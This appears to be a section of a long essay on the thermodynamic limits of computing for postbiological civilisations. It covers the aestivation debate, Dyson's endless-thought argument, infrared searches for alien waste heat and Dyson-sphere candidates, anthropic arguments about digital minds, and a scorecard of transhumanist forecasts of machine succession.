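A civilisation could not get the full gain of 10³⁰ in practice, because its computers would warm themselves. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies, with a radius of 163 million light years. If it used a total of one watt, its own waste heat would keep it at 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ K, about 10¹⁹ times hotter than the floor. (Even so, that one watt could erase 3.8 × 10³³ bits a second, more than half of what humanity's entire energy supply could erase at room temperature.)

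This gives the civilisation a reason to compute slowly. The temperature of a radiating object rises with the fourth root of its power, so a computer that uses energy 10,000 times more slowly can run ten times colder, and each joule can erase ten times as many bits. The total number of bits the civilisation can erase then depends mostly on how long it can last.

| What limits the civilisation | Temperature | Power | Total erasures, according to Sandberg and colleagues |
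|---|---|---|---|
| Protons decay, so it has only 10³³ years | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | 5.7 × 10²¹ W | 10⁸⁰ |
| Below 10⁻⁸ K, further cooling does little to prevent errors | 10⁻⁸ K | 10¹⁰ W | 10⁹³ |
| Only its supply of mass | Close to 10⁻³⁰ K | Around 10⁻⁷⁵ W | 10¹¹⁵ |

The first total looks like a mistake. A power of 5.7 × 10²¹ watts for 10³³ years gives 1.8 × 10⁶² joules, enough for about 10⁹⁰ erasures at that temperature. The other two totals are consistent with the same energy supply.

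At today's 2.7 K, that energy could erase about 7 × 10⁸⁴ bits. Waiting and then computing slowly would therefore multiply the total by about 400,000 if protons decay as predicted, and by about 270 million in the 10⁻⁸ K case, which Sandberg and colleagues consider more realistic. Only the last case comes close to 10³⁰, but there the civilisation has to pause for about 10¹⁷ years after each erasure to get rid of the heat, so it would need about 10¹³² years to finish. Nobody knows whether protons decay, but matter would have to survive vastly longer than anyone has been able to test.

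### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can do much of its work without erasing any. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so we can work out the input from the output. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from three pairs of inputs, so the gate has lost information.

In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed how to avoid such losses. A reversible computer keeps every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards to return its working memory to its starting state. In principle, only setting the input and writing the answer require a minimum amount of energy, and the steps in between can use as little as we like.

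Correcting errors still requires erasing information. Suppose that one in every million bits in a trillion-bit memory flips by accident. To flip those million bits back, the computer must find out which ones they were, and the record of their positions fills up memory that it must eventually clear. By Shannon's formula, this record contains about 21 million bits, or 21 for each error. The computer can delay the erasure by moving the record into spare memory, but the spare memory will run out.

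Errors are rarer at low temperatures and in heavier, sturdier memory. But they never stop, because particles occasionally tunnel through the barriers that hold a bit in place. Over about 10⁶⁵ years, tunneling makes even solid matter flow like a liquid.

Speed also has a cost. Pushing a calculation forward at a finite rate creates something like friction, which falls as the computer slows down. A slower computer, however, suffers more errors per step. If each step takes time τ, its cost is roughly

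cost per step = a/τ + bτ

where a measures the friction and b the rate of errors. The cost is lowest when τ = √(a/b). If errors became a hundred times rarer, the best policy would be to take ten times as long over each step, and each step would cost a tenth as much. So even a civilisation of very patient reversible computers would use up its resources eventually.

### Do aliens need to wait?

Bennett, Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel (2019) dispute the case for waiting in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. Sandberg and colleagues count a civilisation's resources in joules, but the three argue that the resource erasing uses up is negentropy, which measures how far a system is from its most disordered state. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature.

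A blank memory tape is the simplest example. A computer can swap a faulty bit for a zero from the tape, which uses up one blank place regardless of the sky's temperature.

Temperature differences work the same way. An engine can run on the heat flowing between two one-kilogram blocks of copper, one at 400 K and one at 200 K, and use the work to erase bits, putting the unwanted entropy into the cooler block. By the time both blocks reach 300 K, it could have erased up to about 4.7 × 10²⁴ bits. The temperature of the cosmic background does not affect this limit, because no heat has gone into the sky.

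The present universe is full of such differences, with hot stars next to cold planets and hydrogen that has not yet fused. Sandberg said in Universe Today's *Maybe the Aliens Aren't Hiding, they're Sleeping* that it was best to wait "unless there is some magical energy source or entropy sink". If Bennett and colleagues are right, ordinary matter is already such an entropy sink.

They conclude that a civilisation gains from waiting only after it has met two conditions. It must control all the matter it can reach, well enough to prevent unwanted mixing or heat leaks. It must also have used up the differences within that matter, so that everything is at the same temperature and the only remaining difference is between the matter and the sky.

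At that point, Sandberg and colleagues' reasoning does apply. Suppose that the matter has a constant heat capacity C and a temperature T_R, and that the sky is at a lower temperature T. The number of bits that the matter can erase before it becomes as cold as the sky is

N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

One example is matter at 300 K under a sky that cools from 3 K to 0.3 K, with bit erasures counted in units of C/(k ln 2), where C is the matter's heat capacity and k is Boltzmann's constant.

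| Strategy | Erasures |
|---|---|
| Use the whole difference at 3 K, then keep pace with the sky as it cools | 94 |
| Use the whole difference at 3 K, then wait and use what is left at 0.3 K | 101 |
| Wait until the sky reaches 0.3 K, then start | 992 |

A civilisation that cools in step with the sky gains almost nothing, because the temperature difference it can use is always small. If it used the fall from 3 K to 0.3 K in ten equal-ratio steps, it would gain only 0.29 units, and with a hundred steps only 0.027.

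Bennett and colleagues argue that the civilisation need not wait, although the last row seems to favour waiting. It could build a large, empty, insulated box in space. The radiation inside would start at 3 K, like the radiation outside, so the box could serve as the cold side of an engine. Entropy would go into the box and stay there. The civilisation could repeat this with new boxes as long as it had matter for the walls.

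It would lose very little by doing this. If the final sky is much colder than the civilisation's sealed store, which has energy U and entropy S, the store can eventually erase about

(U/T − S) / (k ln 2)

bits, where T is the sky's final temperature. Erasing a bit inside the sealed store now leaves U unchanged and raises S by k ln 2. It therefore takes one bit off the eventual total, and not 10³⁰ bits. The expensive mistake is to let heat escape into a warm sky, because that lowers U.

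The boxes would have to be enormous because the background radiation is so thin. Even a box 1,200 kilometres on each side would warm up by about a fifth if it absorbed the heat of one kilogram of copper at 300 K. Larger boxes need less wall area per unit of volume, but they would be useful only to a civilisation that could already build on the scale of stars.

A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, objected that real containers always leak, so some of the heat would escape into a sky still too warm. This is true, but a waiting civilisation has to store its energy for a trillion years, and its stores will leak too. The reader also agreed that aliens who planned to wait would first want to stop the universe's existing differences from running down.

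Sandberg confirmed to Bennett and colleagues that they had summarised his argument fairly, but he and his co-authors do not seem to have published a reply. Their original paper does mention a cold sink available now, a black hole with the mass of a billion Suns. It is far colder than the background radiation and will stay colder for another 520 billion years. Heat flows very slowly at such temperatures, so this sink would suit only a civilisation willing to wait.

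The rebuttal convincingly answers the claim that aliens should be inactive, but the far future may still be better for computing. Once everything within reach is at one temperature, the number of erasures still possible depends on how cold the sky becomes, and it could far exceed the number already made. A civilisation that wanted to maximise its total computing would probably do most of it late, but it could also be active now, and it would have a strong reason to take control of as much matter as possible. In Overcoming Bias' *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson adds that such a civilisation would want to run its computers slowly, but that this is a reason to start early.

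Bennett and colleagues admit their model is crude. It treats the sky as an infinite heat bath and ignores both the size of atoms and the difficulty of exchanging heat with radiation that keeps getting thinner. They say these complications could undermine both their argument and the one they criticise.

### Size against delay

The speed of light also limits a civilisation that wants to think quickly. The physicist Frank Wilczek, whose argument appears in Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018), points out that light travels just over an inch between the steps of a computer running at 10 gigahertz. If all the parts of a mind need up-to-date information from one another at every step, a fast mind has to be small.

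But a cold mind has to be large, because it needs a big surface to get rid of its heat. One example is a hypothetical spherical computer that uses one gigawatt, about as much as the largest new AI data centres, and cools itself only by radiation.

| Temperature | Diameter | Time for light to cross it | Most erasures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 830 metres | 2.8 microseconds | 3.5 × 10²⁹ |
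| 30 K | 83 kilometres | 280 microseconds | 3.5 × 10³⁰ |
| 10⁻⁸ K, in the far future | 79 million light years | 79 million years | 10⁴⁰ |

At a given power, making the computer ten times colder allows ten times as many erasures, but messages take a hundred times as long to cross it. The delay would matter little to a civilisation of separate individuals, but a single mind as large as the computer in the last row would take at least 79 million years to reach any decision that involved all its parts.

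Thinking slowly might not bother a mind if its sense of time depends on how fast it computes, because it would not notice the slowdown. In the far future, it would also miss few outside events. In a galaxy with rivals, however, a mind that took millions of years to react would be easy to attack. Wilczek's small, fast thinkers would be safer from attack, and their size would also make them hard to find.

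### Could thought go on for ever?

In *Time Without End* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson tried to show that life could think for ever on a finite supply of energy. He assumed substrate independence and a universe that would keep cooling towards absolute zero. He also proposed a scaling law, under which a copy of a creature running at half the temperature would have exactly the same experiences at half the speed.

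Under this law, a colder creature uses less energy per thought and has fewer thoughts per second, so its power use falls with the square of its temperature. But the maximum rate at which a given amount of matter can radiate heat falls with the cube of the temperature, so a creature that kept cooling would eventually produce heat faster than it could lose it. Dyson's solution was for the creature to hibernate for longer and longer periods while its radiators went on working.

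In his example, temperature falls with time as t^(−3/8), and so does the share of time that the creature spends awake. The rate of experience is proportional to this share multiplied by the temperature, and the rate of energy use to the share multiplied by the temperature squared:

total experience ∝ ∫ t^(−3/4) dt, which grows without limit

total energy ∝ ∫ t^(−9/8) dt, which approaches a fixed amount

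A society as complex as present-day humanity could therefore live through an infinite number of moments on about 6 × 10³⁰ joules. Dyson described this as eight hours of the Sun's output, but it is closer to four and a half. Experience would accumulate so slowly that the universe would have to become 16 times older for the society's total experience to double.

In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which implies that the universe will never cool below a certain temperature. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, pointed out that Dyson's plan fails in such a universe. Once creatures can't get any colder, each moment of thought uses at least a fixed amount of energy, so a finite supply is enough for only so many moments.

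Krauss and Starkman argue that the plan would fail even without a floor. A hibernating society needs an alarm clock, which uses energy, and any clock built from a finite amount of matter will eventually break, with nobody awake to mend it. They also argue that no civilisation can gather infinite energy, however the universe expands, and that finite matter can hold only a finite memory, so a society that keeps learning must keep erasing. Each erasure gives off heat and leaves the system in a lower energy state, which cannot go on forever because a finite system does not have an endless series of lower states.

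Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, replied that they were right about digital life but that analogue life might still survive. A digital memory uses separate states with a fixed energy gap between them. When the temperature falls far below that gap, the memory freezes, so it can still store information but no longer process it. Dyson's example of analogue life was the intelligent cloud of dust grains in Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*. Given a choice between that cloud and a computer, he "would go for the black cloud every time". The cloud could expand as it cooled, and the number of states open to each grain would grow, with no fixed energy gap to freeze it.

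If Dyson is right, the transition to digital minds might be only another phase, and the longest-lasting minds would be postbiological but not digital. His argument still depends on the universe cooling towards absolute zero. If the temperature instead levelled off above zero, dealing with errors and waste heat would take a minimum amount of energy in the cloud, just as it would in a computer. The cloud also couldn't expand for ever, because its outer parts would eventually pass beyond one another's horizons and lose contact.

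### Can processing be unlimited?

If the universe's expansion keeps accelerating as it does now, anyone can process only a finite amount of information. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman calculate that a civilisation could collect about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules if it sent out machines at nearly the speed of light to turn matter into radiation and beam it home. Dividing that energy by the Landauer limit at the floor temperature gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. If the machines computed where they were instead, they could process only about a sixth as much, because they would have to finish before they lost contact with home.

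This number is so large that it would hardly constrain most goals. Dyson estimated that a human uses up about 10²³ bits of entropy per second, counting everything the body does to stay alive. Even at that high rate, 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits would be enough for about 5 × 10⁸⁷ human lifetimes.

All the possible ways around the limit are speculative. The acceleration might weaken, which would remove the floor, but Krauss and Starkman's other objections to endless thought would remain. They also mention a much more speculative possibility, that a civilisation might create new universes and send information into them.

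A perfectly reversible computer that never made an error could run for ever without erasing anything. But a memory of n bits has only 2ⁿ possible states, so a sealed computer with finite memory must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself exactly. A mind running on it would then have no new thoughts. Endless repetition would be worthless to a mind that values discovery, but a mind that enjoyed the repeated experiences might accept it.

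Krauss and Starkman calculate that if computing power doubled every 18 months, it would reach their limit in at most 600 years. Growth would have to stop even sooner, because a civilisation can get no more than 600 light years from home in that time, and that region contains only a few million stars. The volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, so a population that doubles at regular intervals will eventually outgrow it. Digital minds that kept multiplying would therefore run short of energy before they could reach nearly all of the universe.

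## Do the sky and our own existence count for or against the claim?

The transition thesis on its own predicts almost nothing about the sky, since a civilisation that runs on computers might use no more energy than a biological one. The demand thesis predicts more, because minds that wanted as much processing as they could get would collect enormous amounts of energy and release nearly all of it as heat, which telescopes might detect. The two theses together also affect what kind of mind we should expect to be, since it is odd that we are biological if digital minds vastly outnumber biological ones.

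### Waste heat from galaxies

A civilisation that surrounds its stars with solar collectors blocks some of their visible light and re-emits that energy as infrared. Collectors at 300 K glow most brightly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres. NASA's WISE satellite, which mapped the whole sky in 2010 at wavelengths from 3.4 to 22 micrometres, was well suited to finding them.

The G-HAT survey (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technology) used WISE to examine entire galaxies. A civilisation that can travel between stars has had enough time to fill its galaxy, so most galaxies should be either empty or full. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) surveyed about 100,000 galaxies and found none that turned more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared heat. If the survey missed nothing, we can be 95% confident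 that fewer than about three galaxies in 100,000 host a civilisation that does this. Fifty galaxies were bright enough in the infrared to be turning more than half of their starlight into heat, but dust around young stars produces a similar glow.

Radio observations help to tell the two apart. Galaxies that are forming many stars are bright at both infrared and radio wavelengths, whereas waste heat should add only infrared. *The application of the Mid-IR radio correlation to the Ĝ sample* (Garrett, 2015) used this test on 93 of the G-HAT galaxies and concluded that it could remove many false alarms. *Searching for Kardashev Type III civilisations from High q-Value Sources* (Chen and Garrett, 2021) examined 16,367 sources and picked out four. Two of them are so little studied that Chen and Garrett still count them as possible hosts of such civilisations.

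In August 2026, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues reported a much more sensitive search in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*. They modelled 129 nearby galaxies in 24 bands from the ultraviolet to the mid-infrared. A galaxy's ultraviolet and visible light shows roughly how many stars it has and how much its dust should glow, so any infrared beyond that could be a civilisation's waste heat. To test the method, they added simulated waste heat to the data. To be detected about half the time, it had to reach 4% or 5% of the starlight in elliptical galaxies and about 20% in star-forming spirals. They found no sign of waste heat in the real galaxies and conclude that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies host a civilisation using a quarter of the starlight.

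For galaxies with few young stars and no dominant active black hole, the typical upper limit on a civilisation's energy use was 0.3% of the starlight. This is strict for a search of this kind, but a civilisation in a galaxy as bright as ours could still use the output of around a hundred million Suns without exceeding it.

The limits also apply only to collectors warmer than about 100 K. Below about 25 K, collectors would emit outside all 24 bands, and a galaxy full of them would look like a normal galaxy with fewer stars. A civilisation with enough material might prefer to run its computers that cold. Curtis and colleagues also describe a 2016 search in which Brian Lacki looked for galaxies enclosed so completely that they radiate just above the temperature of the cosmic background, and found none among roughly three million. But both searches would have missed a civilisation that used a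 tenth of its galaxy's starlight at 20 K.

### Ten unusual stars

Astronomers have also looked for Dyson spheres around individual stars. Griffith and colleagues describe earlier searches of 545 nearby stars that found no nearly complete sphere. The largest recent search is Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University. In its second paper, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) screened about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light years and found seven with unexplained infrared emission. All seven are red dwarfs, the smallest and most common kind of star. The emission would fit collectors at 100 to 275 K that catch 7% to 17% of the star's light.

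In the third paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) added three similar stars and found that all ten otherwise look like ordinary red dwarfs. Young stars often have warm dust around them, but these showed no sign of being young.

The infrared could also come from something behind the star. WISE blurs together everything within about 6 arcseconds at 12 micrometres, and within about 12 arcseconds at 22 micrometres (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Some galaxies contain a bright central black hole hidden by hot dust, which makes them faint in visible light and bright in the infrared. If such a galaxy lay almost directly behind a red dwarf, WISE would record a single star with too much infrared.

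| Candidate | Evidence for a background galaxy by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| G | Radio telescopes located an active galaxy more than 5 arcseconds from the star |
| D and E | The James Webb Space Telescope photographed a galaxy about 1 arcsecond from each star |
| B and C | Strong evidence in older images and radio surveys |
| A | A nearby radio source that is probably a galaxy |
| F, H and J | Marginal |
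| I | None yet |

Most of the less certain entries come from *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026), which checked whether the infrared was centred on the star. It found no obvious sign of a galaxy near D or I. But the Webb images in the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) show a galaxy behind D, so the lack of a sign near I is only weak evidence that no galaxy is there.

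Zackrisson and colleagues also explain why the project had underestimated this problem. A given star has about a 1.2 in 100,000 chance of having a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds of it. Suazo and colleagues applied this probability to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three coincidences. But infrared from a background galaxy could be the only reason a star was in that group. Applying the same probability to all five million stars gives about 60. Zackrisson and colleagues think 60 is too many, because other checks would have rejected most of these cases, but they consider it entirely possible that dusty galaxies explain all seven original candidates. *A Less Terrifying Universe* (2025) mentions 54 candidates from a separate search by Contardo and Hogg, which would need the same scrutiny.

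### How much an empty sky rules out

These results count against the combined claim that civilisations are common, last a long time, spread widely and want nearly unlimited energy, because we should then see their waste heat. If we see none, at least one of these four claims is probably false, but the searches don't show which.

How much you should doubt the demand thesis therefore depends on how common you thought civilisations were. Suppose you give the thesis an even chance, and that the searches would certainly have succeeded if it were true and civilisations were common.

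| Your initial probability that civilisations are common | Probability of the demand thesis before the searches | After the searches |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 50% | 47% |

The empty sky counts heavily against the idea of a galaxy full of data-hungry machines, but hardly at all against Mayr's view that civilisations are extremely rare. It is also very weak evidence about the transition thesis, because a biological civilisation that used a galaxy's starlight would be just as bright.

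### Quiet explanations

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) concludes that civilisations using most of a galaxy's starlight are very rare, but adds in a footnote that they might all lack waste heat that WISE could detect. Several theories try to explain why advanced minds would be so hard to see. Their common weakness is that we would also see an empty sky if nobody were there. The theories differ in how easily further evidence could refute them.

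| Explanation | What old civilisations do | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcension | Turn inward, to small and dense computers | A civilisation that has spread across a galaxy |
| Migration | Move to the cold outer galaxy | Advanced technology concentrated among the inner stars |
| Dormancy | Sleep, while machines protect their resources | Natural processes wasting those resources unchecked |
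| Short detection window | Soon adopt technology we can't detect | Many fast-advancing civilisations that stay visible for thousands of years |
| Quiet expansion filter | Send out small probes, if they get that far | Evidence of an old, stable civilisation that could have reached us |

The futurist John Smart proposed transcension, which *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* summarises as a move towards dense, efficient computation instead of colonisation. A dense computer must still shed its heat, so turning inward hides a civilisation only if it uses modest power. Transcension therefore fits the transition thesis much better than the demand thesis. It also explains the silence only if practically every civilisation turns inward, which makes it easy to refute in principle, although there may be nothing for us to find if it is true.

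In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, Ćirković and Bradbury argue that computing civilisations will move towards the edge of the galaxy, where there is less starlight to warm their computers. They would stop where matter became too scarce. SETI has mostly searched elsewhere, so on this view its failure is no surprise.

The incentive to move looks weak on Ćirković and Bradbury's own figures. In the Sun's neighbourhood, starlight has less than twice the energy density of the cosmic background radiation. A large black object there with no power source of its own would settle at about 3.5 K, compared with 2.7 K in complete darkness. Moving from there to the darkest place available would therefore allow at most about 30% more erasures per joule. A computer that used much power would gain even less, because its own heat would matter more than the starlight.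 Ćirković and Bradbury also give chemical reasons for moving outward, but it seems unlikely that nearly every civilisation would make a long migration for less than a third more computing.

The dormancy hypothesis makes the most specific predictions. Whether or not waiting saves energy, a sleeping civilisation would want its resources to be there when it woke. Stars more than 25 times as massive as the Sun collapse into black holes, and Sandberg and colleagues estimate that about 2.5% of the matter that goes into new stars is lost this way. Guardian machines could prevent this by adding dust to star-forming gas clouds. The dust would cool the gas and make it break up into smaller stars. A galaxy like ours would need only about three Earth masses of dust a year.

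A galaxy managed this way should have few heavy blue-white stars and no sudden bursts of star formation, but astronomers see plenty of both. The Orion Nebula contains a star of about 30 solar masses, and the galaxy behind candidate E is forming stars in a dusty burst. If the guardians also wanted to keep dark matter, they would have to stop galaxies from colliding. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that diverting one galaxy would release as much light as 500 trillion Suns for a billion years. We see nothing like that, so any sleepers nearby must care little about such losses.

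Sandberg does not believe the dormancy hypothesis, but he told Gizmodo that "if you don't check your less favoured hypotheses you are not doing science". He also suggested testing it more directly by launching self-replicating probes and seeing whether the guardians come to stop them, though he admitted this might be very risky.

Michael Garrett's explanation is about timing. In the 2025 paper in which he assumes that existing aliens are already postbiological, Garrett supposes that we can detect a civilisation only while its technology lies between two levels, K_min and K_max. If technology grows exponentially at a rate α, the civilisation stays detectable for

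τ = (1/α) ln(K_max / K_min)

Garrett takes the upper level to be a million times the lower one. A millionfold improvement takes about 20 doublings, so the window lasts about 20 doubling times. That is roughly 2,000 years if technology doubles every century, 500 years if it doubles every 25 years, and 100 years if it doubles every five. A postbiological civilisation whose technology doubled every year would be detectable for only about 20 years. On Garrett's optimistic assumptions, one technological civilisation appears in our galaxy per century, so an average of only 0.2 of them would be detectable at any moment.

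This is a good explanation for the lack of radio signals. Our own broadcasts have changed within 50 years from a few powerful transmitters to billions of weak digital devices. It explains the lack of detected waste heat less well, because any civilisation that uses energy must give off heat somewhere, however advanced its technology. One civilisation per century also adds up to 100 million over ten billion years. If even a small fraction survived, every survivor would have to avoid leaving conspicuous structures, beacons or probes. Garrett acknowledges that old infrastructure and automatic beacons could stay visible much longer than the window, and so recommends searching for waste heat.

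His model would also be hard to refute. If growth rates vary, we will tend to find slow civilisations first because they stay visible longest, so finding one would fit the model quite well.

In June 2026 Sergey Ivliev proposed the quiet expansion filter, an argument that starts from how little energy an interstellar probe would need. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which is what a large power station produces in half a day. It could cross the galaxy in about ten million years, less than 0.1% of the galaxy's age. A civilisation that launched one probe a year could reach all of the 10,000 or so nearest stars. Ivliev argues that once AI can run industry in space without help, expansion becomes so useful that at least some civilisations would pursue it, even if it produces no visible empire. Since we have found no probes,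 he concludes that old, stable civilisations with this ability probably never arose close enough to reach us.

Unlike Garrett, Ivliev treats silence as evidence that nobody is there. The absence of known probes is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a ten-kilogram probe could be smaller than a suitcase, and nobody has searched more than a tiny part of the Solar System for objects that size. A thorough search that found nothing would strengthen his case considerably, while finding a single ancient probe would refute it and be the best evidence so far that machine intelligence spreads.

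### If most minds are digital, why are we biological?

The other argument needs no telescope. If digital minds outnumber biological ones by a million to one, a mind picked at random would almost certainly be digital, yet we seem to be biological. (Dick's one in a million counts civilisations, not minds.)

Suppose two histories of the universe seem equally likely to you. In one, there are only ever a trillion minds, all biological. In the other, there are the same trillion biological minds and a million trillion digital ones.

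Philosophers disagree about how to reason from the fact that you are biological. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of all the minds that ever actually exist. A random mind is certain to be biological in the first history but has only a one-in-a-million chance of being biological in the second. Finding that you are biological therefore lowers the odds of the digital history against the other by a factor of a million. Someone who began 99.9% sure that most minds are digital would end up thinking it only 0.1% likely.

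Under the self-indication assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from all the minds that *might* have existed, so histories with more minds get more weight. Before you consider what kind of mind you are, your existence favours the digital history by a million to one. Learning that you are biological then favours the other history by the same factor, so the two effects cancel.

| | All biological | Mostly digital |
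|---|---|---|
| Chance that a random mind is biological | 100% | 0.0001% |
| Weight for the number of minds | 1 | 1 million |
| Your probability, under self-sampling | 99.9999% | 0.0001% |
| Your probability, under self-indication | 50% | 50% |

The cancellation is exact because both histories contain the same number of biological minds. In general, self-indication favours whichever history has more minds in our position, however many other minds it has. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that this rule supports the dormancy hypothesis, because a colder universe could contain far more minds. But that advantage disappears once we account for the fact that we live now, before the universe has cooled, unless many of the later minds have experiences like ours.

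Each rule has consequences that are hard to accept. Self-sampling leads to the doomsday argument, that humanity probably won't last long because if it did, we would be living implausibly near its beginning. This argument would count just as heavily against a future with a million trillion more *biological* people, so the problem is not specific to digital minds. Self-indication has the opposite fault. If two theories of the universe fitted all the observations equally well but one implied a trillion times as many people like us, anyone following this rule would be almost certain of that theory without further experiments. Nobody has found a rule that avoids all such results, so the argument from our own case is much less secure than the arithmetic suggests.

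### Who counts as an observer?

Even someone who accepts self-sampling can object that "all minds" is the wrong group to sample from. Roughly ten quintillion insects are alive today, more than a billion for every person. If insects count as minds, we should be amazed to be human, and self-sampling would give us strong reason to doubt that there are so many insects, even though we can count them. This suggests that the group should include only minds that could ask the question, or perhaps only those that could be unsure of the answer. In the latter case, a digital mind that knew it was digital would be outside the group, and our being biological would not be evidence against a digital future.

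The group can also be too narrow. If it contained only people with exactly our evidence, nothing we learned about our place in the universe could count for or against a theory in this way. Without an agreed way to choose the group, people can pick one that gives the answer they want.

Another reply is that the machines may not be conscious, in which case we could not have been one of them, however many there are. This objection would not undermine the replacement route. Self-sampling would even treat the fact that we are biological as evidence that advanced machines are not conscious. That seems far too easy a way to settle whether machines are conscious, which is one more reason to distrust self-sampling.

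The third reply is that we can observe only that we seem to be biological, and we may in fact be digital. In 2003 Bostrom argued that if advanced civilisations run many detailed simulations of their ancestors, most people with experiences like ours are living in a simulation. Sandberg and colleagues think that both rules may support this conclusion if the far future contains enough computing.

Under self-sampling, the reply removes the objection only if a large share of digital minds live in the simulated past. Suppose that one digital mind in 10,000 lives in such a simulation and believes itself biological, and that there are a million digital minds for every biological one. There would then be 100 simulated people for each real one, so you would probably be simulated. But the chance that a random mind seems biological would still be only about one in 10,000, so your experience would still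 count heavily against the digital history. Under self-indication, the same simulations would favour the digital history by about 100 to one, since it would contain about 100 times as many minds in our position.

The simulation reply also conflicts with the one before it, because we could be simulated only if software can be conscious. It weakens the evidence from astronomy too. If we are in a simulation, the infrared searches have examined a simulated sky, and our estimates of how much computing the universe allows depend on laws of physics that may not hold outside it.

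## What do transhumanists predict about machine succession, and should it be welcomed?

Several transhumanists have predicted when humanity's postbiological transition will happen. Some of those dates have passed, so these predictions can be checked, whereas claims about other civilisations may never be testable. Most of the forecasts also include a judgement about whether machine succession, the passing of control over the future from humans to machines, would be good, but that judgement could be wrong even if the forecast is right.

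### Forecasts with dates

In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) expected machines to match human intelligence within forty years and then to improve themselves. He wrote that a world dominated by such machines would differ from ours as much as the living world differs from "the lifeless chemistry that preceded it".

Moravec gave a more detailed timetable in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994). Reptile-scale robots would clean houses and tune cars between 2000 and 2010. Over the next ten years, mammal-scale robots would learn from being told "good!" or "bad!", and by 2030 primate-scale robots would rehearse their actions in simulation. Robots that reasoned like people would arrive between 2030 and 2040 and design their own successors. In *Robot* (1999), he put the first generation at around 2010 and human-level machines at around 2040. He based all these dates on the falling price of computing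 power. He estimated that the retina does the work of a billion computations a second and the whole brain about ten thousand times as much.

People would keep control at first. Around 2050, governments would have lowered the retirement age "towards birth", and people would live on taxes paid by robot companies. Voters would protect their pensions by writing laws directly into the companies' software.

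In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He also gave a wider range, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He described four routes to it: a superhuman AI, a computer network that "wakes up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He expected the new minds produced by any of these routes to create still better ones at an accelerating rate, and he considered human extinction possible.

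The physicist Frank Tipler predicted in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) that human-level machines were about thirty years away. He thought that in the distant future life would fill the universe and draw unlimited energy from the universe's collapse, enough to bring back, as simulations, everyone who had ever lived. Dick describes an earlier argument in which Tipler imagined probes as intelligent as humans colonising the galaxy while still controlled by a flesh-and-blood species.

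Kurzweil forecast in 1999 that a machine would match human intelligence by 2029. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he also predicted successful mind uploading by the end of the 2030s and a Singularity in 2045. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps the 2029 and 2045 dates. He expects people to begin merging with machines in the 2030s, through microscopic robots that link their brains to remote computers.

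### The record so far

| Part of the forecast | What they predicted | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ability | Human level or above by 2023 to 2030 (Vinge), about 2024 (Tipler), 2028 to 2040 (Moravec), 2029 (Kurzweil) | Ahead of nearly all experts at some intellectual work, behind most people at physical work |
| Uploading | By the end of the 2030s (Kurzweil) | No faithful copy of even a worm |
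| Merging | Possible by 2030 (Vinge), under way in the 2030s (Kurzweil) | Implants that help some paralysed people, none that makes anyone superhuman |
| Loss of human control | Soon after superhuman intelligence (Vinge), not before 2050 (Moravec) | People still decide which systems to build and run |

The forecasts of machine ability have been the most accurate. Many experts in the 1990s would have called all of them absurd, but Kurzweil's date now looks likely to be roughly right. Vinge's thirty years were too few, but the wider range of dates he gave has not yet passed. He also wrote that if no Singularity was coming, computer hardware would start to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate its design. Processor clock speeds did stall at about that time, but total computing power kept growing because manufacturers used more processors in parallel.

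The reasoning behind the dates has held up less well than the dates themselves. Moravec estimated that a human-scale robot would need 30 trillion instructions a second, which he expected in the 2030s. Graphics cards for home computers reached a comparable rate by about 2020. Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's power was nearly 700 times as high, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by around 2019, when it bought less than a hundredth of that. Moravec underestimated hardware progress and Kurzweil overestimated it, yet both dates for human-level machines are still plausible, so counting the brain's operations cannot explain why the forecasts have held up.

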